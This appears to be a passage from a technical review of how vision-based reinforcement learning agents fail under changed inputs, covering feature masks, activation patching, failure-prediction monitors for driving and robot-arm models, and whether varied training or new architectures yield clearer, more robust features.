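The Pong explanation identifies the cue and predicts the failures, but fixing them required training new agents. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from their decision-tree agent's inputs, and the agent then learned to play both the normal game and the version with an invisible opponent. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that changing the opponent's behaviour during training also made DQN agents more robust.

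None of this shows which channels carry the opponent's position in a failing convolutional agent. Researchers could first redraw the opponent's paddle at the height of the ball in the LazyEnemy frames before the agent receives them. If the agent then returns the ball, it is following the paddle. They could next restore only the channels that respond to the paddle and see whether that is enough for the agent to return the ball.

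### Masks for familiar and unfamiliar roads

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, compared what a driving agent uses on familiar and unfamiliar roads. They trained convolutional agents with reinforcement learning to follow a lane in the Duckietown simulator, on a single map, and tested them on ten maps with different routes and backgrounds. They then trained a second network to produce masks, as Yang and colleagues later did. It minimises the sum over frames of

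½ ‖π(m·s) − π(s)‖² + α·Σm

The first term keeps the policy's action on the masked frame m·s close to its action on the original frame s, and the second again favours a small mask. The agent's own convolutional layers form the first half of the mask network. Shi and colleagues trained only the second half, on 50,000 frames from the training map.

On familiar roads, the mask kept the white edge line and the yellow centre line. Increasing α narrowed it to the inner sides of the lines and the parts nearest the car. On two unfamiliar maps, the agent came to a left turn surrounded by grass and a lake, a situation it hadn't met in training. The mask gradually lost the white line and highlighted the grass and the lake instead, which Shi and colleagues call an attention shift, and the agent got stuck.

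The turn was new to the mask network too, so the mistake may be in the mask, as it may have been when Yang and colleagues' mask highlighted grass. It is also unclear whether responding to the lake put the agent off course or the agent was already off course when the lake filled its view. Replacing the lake with plain ground at the start of the turn would help distinguish these possibilities.

The agent earned more reward on masked images than on ordinary ones on every map except one, which is better evidence that the background did some harm. Masking is close to a repair, since nothing inside the agent changed, but it works on the input and doesn't show which channels responded to the background. The exception was one of the two maps on which the researchers had seen the attention shift, so masking didn't help on a map where it was most needed.

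Shi and colleagues also scored the masks against lines they had marked by hand. One score is the share of the marked area that the mask keeps, and the other is the share of the background that it removes. For example, if the lines cover 1,000 of the image's 19,200 pixels, a mask that keeps 900 of those pixels and 1,820 of the other 18,200 scores 0.9 on both, and the product of the two scores is 0.81. Across masks made with different values of α, this product was related to the agent's return, with an R² between 0.50 and 0.76 on four maps. The share of background removed had an R² below 0.09 on its own.

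These figures all come from one agent driving with different masks. It drives better when the mask keeps the lines and removes the background, but the figures don't show that the product would predict which of several agents will fail. The hand-marked lines also include the yellow line, which Yang and colleagues later found made little difference to their agent's return.

### A failure predicted in advance

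In a driving simulator, Rupprecht and colleagues used generated images to predict a failure before testing for it. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning in a town where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. The agent's input was a series of images in which each kind of object, such as cars or people, had its own colour. The researchers then generated images for which the agent's estimate of future return was low.

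The images showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never the car about to hit a person. The researchers therefore suspected that the agent hadn't learned that hitting pedestrians was serious. They moved it to a town where people looked at their phones and stepped into the road without checking, and the agent ran them over.

The prediction could easily have turned out wrong, which makes it better evidence than an explanation found after a crash. But the researchers give no collision rate. They also didn't identify a feature inside the network, so the agent may have failed either to detect the pedestrians or to respond to them.

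### A full test for a CarRacing agent

The following hypothetical test combines published methods, and its scores are invented. An agent with the Nature CNN drives well on green grass but badly on purple grass. The test is meant to identify the channels responsible for the failure.

The first step is to render the same moments with green grass and again with purple, which is possible because the simulator stores the car's position and speed and the shape of the track. The frames should come from failed laps as well as good ones, because the views from a car leaving the road never appear in good laps.

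The second step is to find the first layer where the activations diverge. Let h be a layer's activations, x_old and x_new the two versions of a frame, and y_old an unrelated frame with green grass. The divergence is

D = average ‖h(x_new) − h(x_old)‖ / average ‖h(y_old) − h(x_old)‖

A value of 0 means the new colour has no effect on the layer, and a value of 1 means it changes the layer as much as switching to an unrelated frame would. The first layer will almost always change a little, so the result needs to be compared with that for a colour the agent handles well, such as a darker green. The place to start is the first layer where purple causes a much larger divergence than the harmless colour. Calculating D for each channel then shows which ones changed most.

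The third step is to apply activation patching while the agent drives. For every frame, the network first processes the green version and stores its activations. It then processes the purple version with the chosen activations replaced by those from the green version, and the resulting action moves the car.

Replacing a whole layer would reveal nothing about the cause. Each layer in this network receives only the previous layer's output, and nothing carries over between frames, so every later layer would behave as if the grass were green. The score would return to normal whichever layer was replaced, which makes this a useful check that the software works. The informative patches replace only some of a layer's channels, starting in the first layer that diverged and then moving to later ones.

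Suppose the agent averages 880 on green grass and 240 on purple grass, and patching four first-layer channels raises the score to 720. The share of the lost return recovered is

(720 − 240) / (880 − 240) = 480 / 640 = 75%

The quarter of the lost score that the patch doesn't recover may be due to other channels, such as one that now responds to the whole purple field. If patching four random channels instead raises the score only to 304, recovering 10% of the loss, then the original four matter more than most. Copying the original four channels' purple values into a run on green grass should also make the agent drive worse.

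All the runs should use the same large set of tracks. If scores vary as much as they did for the PPO agent in Tang and colleagues' colour test, the 75% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 100 independent episodes per condition.

The last step is to predict which other colours will cause the same failure, as in the table of grass colours, and test them. A lasting repair would have to work without the green version of the frame, which isn't available when the grass really is purple. Ricciardi and colleagues' linear conversion between CarRacing networks suggests that this may be possible if other channels still carry the position of the road. Researchers can also repair a model without explaining the failure. In 2026, removing three features improved a driving model's score, although no one had identified what those features responded to.

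### Objections to this kind of explanation

After seeing an agent crash, anyone can find a feature that seems to explain it. If a channel counts as unusual when its value is seen in only 5% of ordinary frames, about eight of the CarRacing encoder's 160 channels will look unusual by chance. The CoinRun researchers described their failure cases as cherry-picked, which is reasonable for illustrations but makes them weak evidence. The best protection is to write down predictions before testing. For example, researchers could choose ten new colour schemes and predict which five will make the agent fail. If it fails on exactly five, a random guess would have had a 1 in 252 chance of naming them all correctly.

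Restoring one channel at a time can also mislead when channels back each other up or are needed together. Suppose either of two channels is enough to find the edge of the road, and purple grass silences both. Restoring either one alone recovers 100% of the lost return, so the two shares add up to 200%. If the agent needs both channels, restoring either one alone may recover nothing, and both will look irrelevant. Researchers can deal with this by patching channels in groups as well as singly, and by silencing channels on green grass as well as restoring them on purple grass. If either channel is enough, silencing just one on green grass would do no harm, which would reveal the backup.

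New inputs can also push activations outside the range on which researchers labelled the features. The coin detector's label stopped being reliable when the coin moved, and a channel that was inactive throughout training may have no label. Patching partly avoids this problem because it restores a channel's old values regardless of what the channel responds to. Researchers can then label the channel separately for the new frames. Patched and unpatched values may be incompatible, so it's also worth checking how often the next layer's activations leave their normal range.

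Finally, the result may hold for only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained network may no longer be true after retraining. They trained 512 maze agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still finding its way efficiently. If a quirk occurs in one agent in 500, testing ten agents gives only about a 2% chance of including one that has it. A 95% chance requires testing about 1,500 agents.

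Whether this matters depends on the claim. Explaining why a particular car left the road requires examining only the network that was driving it, and the explanation stays true if that network is retrained. To support a claim about CarRacing agents in general, a study needs to train agents from many seeds and should report how many failed for the same reason.

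## Can the network's internal signals warn of a failure before it happens?

Internal signals have predicted failures several seconds ahead in driving simulators, but predicting a failure is easier than explaining it. A monitor only needs a number that rises before the car leaves the road. If the number rises whenever it snows, and the agent usually crashes in snow, the monitor will appear accurate even though it provides no information about the network's mistake.

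Most monitors compute a score for each frame and warn when it is higher than nearly all the scores recorded in ordinary driving. The score may measure how unfamiliar the image is, how the saliency map changes, or how far the activations are from those seen in training. The driving tests below all used networks trained to imitate human steering, so they are only indirect evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning.

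### Reconstructing the camera image

The monitor SelfOracle, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, doesn't look inside the driving network at all. It uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. Images unlike the training images come out badly. If x is the camera image and x′ the rebuilt one, with width W, height H and C colour values per pixel, the score is

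d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ (x − x′)²

The sum runs over every colour value of every pixel. SelfOracle averages the score over several frames, so one odd frame doesn't set off the alarm.

The researchers set the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to the scores from ordinary driving. In their example, the fitted curve has an average of about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 if they accept false alarms on 5% of ordinary frames, and about 0.065 if they accept them on 1%.

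The researchers tested SelfOracle on three steering networks in the Udacity driving simulator. The networks drove three tracks in rain, snow, fog and a day-and-night cycle, none of which appeared in their training data. An alarm counted only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

At the 5% setting, one of the best versions caught 77% of 526 failures. It gave false alarms in 4.6% of three-second windows in ordinary conditions and 11.9% in changed conditions. At the 1% setting it caught 56%, with false alarms in 0.2% and 5.2% of windows. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its results table doesn't.)

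In the changed conditions, only 28% of the alarms at the looser setting came before a failure. SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as closer to the failure. The researchers warn that this may be because the test tracks had unusual weather or light almost throughout. SelfOracle may therefore have been detecting those conditions more than the approaching failure.

### Watching the saliency map change

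A saliency map depends on the driving network as well as the image, so a monitor given one might detect a badly trained network even on a sunny day, which a monitor given only the image can't do. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network that predicts PilotNet's steering errors, and reports that it predicted them better from saliency maps than from camera images.

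Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, turned SmoothGrad maps into an alarm that needs no examples of failure. They tried three scores: the map's average brightness, its change since the previous frame, and the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from ordinary driving. For a map h_t at time t, they give the change as

(1/WHC) Σ (h_t − h_(t−1))

As written, this formula lets brightening in one place cancel dimming in another. If the bright region moved from the road to the trees and total brightness stayed the same, the score would be zero. Average brightness also can't distinguish a small bright patch from a faint glow over the whole frame. The autoencoder compares maps pixel by pixel, so it can detect both differences.

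The test covered 349 failures of DAVE-2, an NVIDIA design with five convolutional layers. Changes in weather and light caused 34% of them. The rest came from 20 copies of the network that drove in ordinary sunshine but had been made faulty on purpose, for example by mislabelling the training data. The researchers looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before the car left the road.

The version of ThirdEye based on change caught 99% of the failures on average and 98% three seconds ahead, compared with 86% and 75% for SelfOracle. The gap was widest for the faulty copies three seconds ahead, where ThirdEye caught all the failures and SelfOracle caught 54%. In one case, a faulty copy drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle's rose only once the car was off the road and the view had changed. This is good evidence that a signal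 from the network can add something the image alone doesn't provide.

False alarms remain a problem. Only 44% of ThirdEye's alarms in the test were correct, compared with 31% of SelfOracle's. With thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of one-second windows, both systems would raise about three false alarms a minute in ordinary driving. Nearly all the alarms on a normal journey would be false, because failures are much rarer there than in the test.

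### Measuring how unusual the activations are

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of activations is from those seen in training, allowing for how the activations usually vary together. Let h be the list of activations for the current frame and μ their average over the training frames. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair rises and falls together. The distance is

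D(h) = √[ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ]

Suppose one channel responds to the left edge of the road and another to the right edge. Each averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because both edges are usually visible together. The activations (7, 7) and (7, 3) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because the channels rarely move in opposite directions.

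Applying this distance to a whole layer takes a lot of data. The third layer of the CarRacing network has 4,096 values per frame, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries and can't be inverted if there are fewer frames than values. Averaging each channel over its positions leaves 64 values, but it discards information about where the road is in the frame. The distance also counts unusual values in channels that the steering doesn't depend on, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean danger.

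Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested a related idea, using their own version of an earlier method, DeepRoad. It runs the camera image through VGG19, a classifier trained on photographs, reduces the resulting features to three numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest training images. It caught 33% of the failures at the 5% setting, less than half as many as SelfOracle, with a similar number of false alarms. The result is weak evidence about distances between the driving network's own activations, because VGG19 wasn't driving the car and three numbers can't preserve much of what it computes.

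### Comparing several copies of the network

Another approach is to train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and measure how much they disagree. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared this with the earlier monitors. If copy n steers at y_n and the average of the N copies is ȳ, the score is the variance

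u = (1/N) Σ (y_n − ȳ)²

Suppose five copies of the network steer at 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.31 on a familiar road. In snow, they steer at −0.20, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. The average is 0.30 both times, but the variance rises from 0.00012 to 0.116. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that takes less computation. It runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

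Grewal and colleagues used 265 failures of DAVE-2 networks from the same three kinds of test as the ThirdEye study. Each cell below gives the percentage of failures caught, then the percentage of alarms that were correct, averaged over warnings one to three seconds ahead:

| Monitor | Severe weather and darkness | Milder weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 |
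| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 |
| Five copies | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 |
| Fifty copies | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 |

The copies did best overall. Both five and fifty copies caught 84% of failures three seconds ahead, which earlier work in this simulator found to be enough time to avoid a failure at 30 mph. Five copies took 2.5 milliseconds per image, while ThirdEye was far slower because it computes a saliency map for every frame.

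SelfOracle's alarms were more often correct than ThirdEye's in this comparison, the reverse of the ThirdEye study's result. The researchers matched the detection windows to each simulation's frame rate, whereas the earlier studies used a fixed number of frames. They also gave each monitor the threshold that worked best for it in the test, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The reversal suggests that small differences in false alarms between studies are weak evidence that one monitor is better than another.

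Disagreement between copies may be harder to interpret for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Copies that imitate a driver are all trained to reproduce the same steering, but agents trained on reward may learn different, equally safe lines through a bend. Copies that all learned the same shortcut could also agree on the wrong action. But the maze agents that learned to use different colour channels would disagree about a red line, and an alarm could detect that disagreement.

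### Alarms built from a robot arm's features

Two 2026 studies used sparse autoencoders to detect failures of vision-language-action models, which are large transformer networks that control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks by the model OpenVLA, which succeeded in about half of them. Their autoencoder has 2,048 features, with 64 active at a time. They averaged the features over the latest 40 steps, trained a simple classifier on these averages to predict whether the attempt would fail, and tested it on 95 new attempts.

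They also estimated when each failure became unavoidable. They returned the simulator to saved moments and let the model continue several times from each one. The point of no return is the moment after which its estimated chance of success never again exceeds 10%. The results depend on how confident the classifier must be before it raises an alarm:

| Predicted chance of failure needed | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning (steps) |
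|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Before the point of no return, a failing attempt received a higher score than a successful one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 65% using the raw activations, and the margins of error overlap. These results may partly reflect recognition of the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove, so a classifier that only recognised the coffee pots could beat chance. Comparison with the researchers' baseline, which received no input, can't rule this out.

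The features gave some indication of what was going wrong. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was strongest, 29 failed. The feature was usually strong when the arm had almost stopped near its target, which describes the failure but doesn't explain its cause.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, built an alarm whose inputs all have names, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it was still correct at least 90% of the time on new attempts. For each named feature, the monitor records whether it is on, how often it has been on recently, and how often it switches. If z_j are these numbers, w_j their weights, and bars mark the averages for successful attempts, the alarm score s satisfies

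s − s̄ = Σ w_j (z_j − z̄_j)

Each term shows how much one number contributed to the alarm. For example, if "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, the arm is probably about to close its gripper too early.

On four simulated tasks with the model π0.5, the monitor caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. A second monitor, which used all the activations, caught 95% and gave false alarms in 6%. But the first monitor's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, so it mostly detected failures rather than predicting them. On a physical robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator ended failing attempts after about two seconds.

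The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. A language model that wrote notes from the monitor's record named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A feature's name can also misdescribe its effect. Artificially activating the π0.5 feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

### What carries over to a small driving agent

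These models are very different from a CarRacing agent. OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters, while the CarRacing network's convolutional layers have about 76,000 weights. The arm tasks also have clear stages, such as grasping and lifting. A stalled arm can stay stalled for many steps, but a car may leave the road within a few seconds of its first mistake.

Both robot alarms learned from recorded failures, but an agent seeing purple grass for the first time would have no such recordings. The failures came mainly from ordinary attempts or from objects in new positions, not from changed colours or lighting. Rogers and colleagues cite a test closer to the purple-grass case, in which Mahato and Ren found that OpenVLA's activations contain signs of approaching failure when the picture changes.

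The point of no return would be easier to transfer to driving, because a driving simulator can also save the car's state and restart from it. For an agent tested with purple grass, that point would depend on what controls the car next. If the same agent keeps driving, the lap may be lost as soon as the colour changes. If a backup controller brakes the car, an alarm half a second before the car reaches the edge of the road might still be early enough.

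## Do varied training and different network designs give clearer and more robust features?

An agent's features depend on its training and its network's design, and researchers have tried changing both. Some vary the training images more, so that features tied to one colour or place stop being useful. Others redesign the network so that part of it directly shows where the agent gets its information.

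### The diversity hypothesis

The argument for varied training comes from a 2020 study of CoinRun, a game that rearranges its objects in every level. The readable features in that study detected those objects. The researchers generalised this into the diversity hypothesis: readable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. These levels of abstraction run from colours and textures, through objects, to the rules of the game.

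The argument for the "only if" part is that an agent that keeps meeting the same few situations can memorise them, so training doesn't push it to develop features that work elsewhere. The "if" part holds less strictly, because a feature must also help with the task. The researchers still expect it to hold often, because they think a lack of variety is usually what stops an agent from generalising.

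To test the hypothesis, they trained convolutional agents with PPO on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two agents for each size of set. Two researchers then rated eight features per agent without looking up how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents and, for the ratings, over both raters:

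| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Features judged readable (%) | Range of ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so their training scores did not reveal these differences. When the agent was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly during a level, which suggests that it had memorised how long the level takes. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The Gran Turismo agents, whose heat maps highlighted tree lines, also lacked this kind of variety in training, since each trained on one track.

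The two measures don't always rise together. From 100 to 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points while the ratings stayed low, so an agent can generalise somewhat better without its features becoming easier to read.

The researchers call these results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The ratings were subjective, and at 100 levels they ranged from 4% to 53%. The raters could also partly guess the number of levels, because memorisation makes the value estimate smoother. They stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which made finding a trend more likely.

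The experiment also varied only the number of level layouts, so it can't show that variety at one level of abstraction produces readable features at that level. When the researchers varied the artwork instead, activation maximisation still failed. They suggest that too little variety in colours and textures may make features at every level of abstraction harder to visualise, and that the amount of variety needed may depend on what the task demands.

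Later work with moved coins provides indirect evidence on the hypothesis. The training levels varied endlessly, but the coin was always at the end, and no feature detected coins regardless of their surroundings. So variety helps only if it separates the relevant cues. CarRacing generates a new track for each episode, which separates the shape of a bend from its location but never the road from its colour. A direct test would vary the number of tracks and the number of colour schemes independently. If the hypothesis is right, more colour schemes should make the first layer easier to read, and more tracks should do the same for the third.

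### Domain randomisation on two robot arms

Domain randomisation varies how surfaces look, which is closer to the problem of a driving agent that encounters purple grass. Dai and colleagues (2019) studied its effects on agents that had to move a simulated robot arm, either a Fetch or a Jaco, to a red target. The agents learned with PPO from 64-by-64-pixel colour images, and their networks had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a recurrent layer. Some agents also received joint measurements, such as angles and speeds. For half the agents, the simulator randomly changed the colours and textures of everything except the target at every time step.

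The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of the agents that received joint measurements:

| Test | Fetch, ordinary training | Fetch, randomised | Jaco, ordinary training | Jaco, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default picture | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Red cube added | 24.3 | 96.3 | 25.8 | 97.0 |
| Reflective surface | 57.0 | 98.5 | 61.8 | 94.6 |
| Noisy picture | 98.8 | 97.0 | 47.8 | 89.6 |
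| Dim light | 32.5 | 98.3 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.0 | 15.3 | 39.9 | 35.6 |

Randomised training almost removed the confusion caused by the red cube. The Jaco agents with ordinary training seem to have mistaken any large patch with a high red value for the target. When these agents had no joint measurements, a yellow ball, which also has a high red value, cut their success to 28%, while a blue ball cut it only to 72%.

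The randomised agents also coped with reflections, which never appeared in training. But they did badly when the camera moved, and the randomised Jaco agents did worse in dim light than Jaco agents with ordinary training. The randomisation never changed the camera's position or the lighting on the target.

### What changed inside the networks

Dai and colleagues first compared the filters of 40 trained networks. They measured a filter's size by adding up its weights, ignoring their signs. To measure its spatial structure, they split the filter into waves of different directions and spacings, and calculated

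H = −Σ S log S

where S is the share of the filter's strength in each wave. A filter with regular stripes puts most of its strength into a few waves and gets a low H, while a random filter spreads it evenly and gets a high one. The measure has a blind spot, because a filter that detects a single dot also spreads its strength evenly.

With randomised training, first-layer filters had more structure and second-layer filters had larger weights. The researchers compared the distributions with and without randomisation using a statistic that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For structure, it was 0.25 in the first layer and 0.04 in the second. For weight size, it was 0.07 in the first layer and 0.29 in the second. Images from activation maximisation were consistent with this, showing more edge-like patterns in the first layer after randomised training and simpler, more colourful ones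 without it.

They also measured how much the activations depend on the test condition. Let x_n be a network's activations for one image, after reducing them to two numbers. The entanglement score is the average over images of

log [ Σ exp(−‖x_n − x_b‖²/T) / Σ exp(−‖x_n − x_a‖²/T) ]

The sum in the numerator runs over all other images b, and the sum in the denominator runs only over other images a from the same test condition. T sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. If every image's close neighbours come from its own condition, the score is near 0. If two equally common conditions mix completely, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

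Randomised training raised this entanglement score in every layer. For Jaco agents with joint measurements, it rose from 0.11 to 0.65 in the first layer and from 0.66 to 1.37 in the recurrent layer. "Entangled" here means that pictures from different conditions produce similar activations, as they should in a robust encoder. The score doesn't measure whether any one channel is polysemantic.

Ablations didn't support the researchers' expectation that randomised training would make the channels more redundant, so that zeroing any one of them would matter less. Zeroing single channels barely affected the Fetch agents, with or without randomisation. In the Jaco agents, a few first-layer channels mattered a great deal. Zeroing one channel lowered success from 81% to 72%, even though its almost black synthetic image had made it look dead.

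Some of the robustness may come from the recurrent layer rather than the convolutional features. When the researchers fixed the recurrent layer's memory at its average values, success among Jaco agents with joint measurements fell from 99.1% to 74.6% for those trained with randomisation, but only from 99.5% to 94.3% for those with ordinary training. Combining several frames may help when the colours change at every step. A CarRacing agent that sees one frame at a time couldn't do this, so it might benefit less from randomisation.

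### Does the robot-arm study contradict the CoinRun study?

The two studies mostly agree. The CoinRun agent never encountered new textures, and its first layers seemed to hold memorised colour configurations. Dai and colleagues varied the textures and found more structure in the first layer, which fits the diversity hypothesis. But more structured filters aren't necessarily easier to interpret, and nobody rated how interpretable these were.

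Random artwork didn't improve CoinRun's synthetic images, while randomised surfaces changed those of the robot arms. This is the closest the findings come to a conflict. But activation maximisation already worked in CoinRun's first layer and failed in deeper ones. The robot-arm networks are an easier case because they have only two convolutional layers.

One result suggests that varied training does not always make agents more robust. The Jaco agents trained with randomisation but without joint measurements reached the target almost every time with randomised surfaces, but only 65% of the time with the simulator's default appearance. They had evidently overfitted to the randomness, even though the default appearance looks like an easy special case of the random ones. The gap was the same when the surfaces changed once per episode instead of at every step.

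Giving the agents joint measurements closed the gap, probably because they no longer had to find the arm in the picture. A CarRacing agent trained on randomly coloured grass could have the same weakness, so researchers should also test it on ordinary green grass. Dai and colleagues also found that agents trained with randomisation needed more experience to learn the task.

### Passing on only the positions of a few patches

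The attention agent that Tang and colleagues built for CarRacing has a readable part by design. It has no convolutional encoder. It cuts the 96-by-96-pixel frame into overlapping patches 7 pixels wide and 4 pixels apart, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 patches. Each patch has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 colour values, so the frame becomes a matrix X with 529 rows and 147 columns. The agent then calculates

A = softmax( (XW_k)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147 )

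The learned matrices W_k and W_q reduce each patch to four numbers. Comparing every patch with every other gives a 529 × 529 table, and the softmax turns each row into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row can be read as one patch dividing a single vote among all the patches. With three patches, the votes might be:

| Voting patch | For patch 1 | For patch 2 | For patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
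| Patch 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Patch 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Patch 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The real agent selects the ten patches with the most votes and passes only their positions, as 20 numbers, to a small recurrent network that drives the car. The patch selector has 1,184 learned weights and the driving network has 2,483, for a total of 3,667. The PPO agent in the same comparison has 445,955.

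This design does not lower the score on the ordinary game, where the agent averaged 914, but it makes training harder. Choosing the top ten patches is an all-or-nothing step that blocks the usual gradient calculation, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm. Each round tried 256 versions of the agent for 16 episodes each, and the agent needed up to 1,000 rounds, or about 4 million episodes, to reach the passing score.

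The selected patches show exactly where the driving network gets its information, which no saliency map can guarantee. They lay mostly along the road's edges, and the highest-ranked ones contained the red and white markers at bends. The design also helps explain why the agent kept most of its score when the picture changed, since such a change can affect the driving only by altering which patches are selected or how they rank.

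But the selected patches don't show why they were selected. The selector still works from colour values, which explains how a false lane beside the road could attract the agent. When the researchers replaced the grass with an online video, the car stopped and the selected patches ended up on a cat in the video.

The patches an agent selects can also mislead a viewer about its driving strategy. Tang and colleagues trained new agents with random noise in place of the grass. These agents selected patches of noise and never the road, but still achieved average scores of 577 with ten patches and 660 with twenty. The researchers call this a noise-avoiding policy. The noise shows where the road isn't, so an agent can steer by it.

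It also isn't clear how much of the robustness comes from selecting patches, since the comparison agents differ in size, encoder and training too. Evolution alone can't explain the robustness, because the genetic agent also evolved and performed badly when colours were altered. A fairer comparison would use an equally small network that receives the whole frame.

### Lining up the mask with the picture

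In *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, Pham and Cangelosi (2025) present the Interpretable Feature Extractor, which keeps the convolutional layers but adds a readable mask. They designed it to fix a problem with maps made from convolutional features. Neighbouring receptive fields usually overlap, so one object can activate several positions, and stretching the small feature map over the frame puts the highlights in the wrong place.

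The error can be large in the CarRacing encoder, where a single pixel can affect up to 25 of the 64 positions in a third-layer channel. Stretching the 8 × 8 map over the frame makes each position 12 pixels wide, although the receptive fields are only 8 pixels apart. The leftmost highlight appears 12 pixels too far left and the rightmost one 16 pixels too far right, so a viewer could easily mistake a kerb for the grass beside it.

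In the new design, the first filters move by their own width, so each position covers a separate block of the picture. If z_i is the list of activations at position i, two small fully connected layers turn it into a single score e_i. The mask and the masked activations are

α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ exp(e_k)

z_i′ = α_i z_i

The weights α_i add up to 1 across the image, so increasing one reduces the others. A position whose score is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. Ordinary overlapping convolutional layers then process the masked activations. The whole network trains together on reward, so nobody has to label the important objects.

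Pham and Cangelosi tested the design on 57 Atari games with a version of Rainbow. The table gives scores as a percentage of human performance. The paper labels the larger figures medians and the smaller ones means, but the labels are probably swapped, because a few games with very high scores usually pull the mean far above the median.

| Network | Probable mean | Probable median |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 922 | 140 |
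| Overlapping convolution with a mask | 955 | 146 |
| Separate blocks and mask only | 896 | 134 |
| Full design | 944 | 157 |

Using only separate blocks lowers performance somewhat, but the overlapping layers after the mask restore it. In the researchers' examples, masks from separate blocks followed the ball in Pong and the cars in Enduro more closely than masks from overlapping layers did.

They judged the masks by eye, however, and reported clear ones even in games where the agent scored poorly, so a clear mask is not evidence that the agent has learned the game. A low weight also doesn't prove that a region is irrelevant, because the weight is never exactly zero and later layers can amplify what gets through. One could test whether low-weight regions matter by replacing their activations with averages and checking whether the action stays the same.

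There is little evidence that the design makes agents more robust. Pham and Cangelosi didn't test altered colours or backgrounds. They did take an agent trained on one of two games, Krull and Hero, and run it on the other. They found that the mask still highlighted sensible places, but they judged this from the masks and not from the agent's score. An agent can look at the right place in an unfamiliar picture and still choose the wrong action.

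### Hiding everything except the objects

OCCAM, introduced by Blüml and colleagues in 2025, changes the input and leaves the convolutional network as it is. It draws a box around each object and blacks out the rest of the frame. It has four versions: object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks turn every box white, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate black-and-white image.

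Overall, PPO agents trained on Atari games with the masks matched or beat those trained on ordinary frames. In Ms. Pac-Man, the average score rose from 3,174 with ordinary frames to 5,880 with object masks and 7,188 with planes, although all the masks hide the maze. The main drawback is that the masks require an object detector. Training with planes also takes longer, at 6 to 10 hours per game compared with 2 to 4 for the other masks.

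The gain in robustness here comes from the readable part, because the learning algorithm is the same and only the input differs. With binary masks, the network never receives the colours, so recolouring an object can't affect the driving or playing as long as the box stays in place. In these tests, the boxes came from OCAtari, a library that supplies object positions for Atari games. But a driving agent would need a detector that works on the changed picture, and the case of TransFuser++ shows that a detector can miss an unfamiliar obstacle completely.

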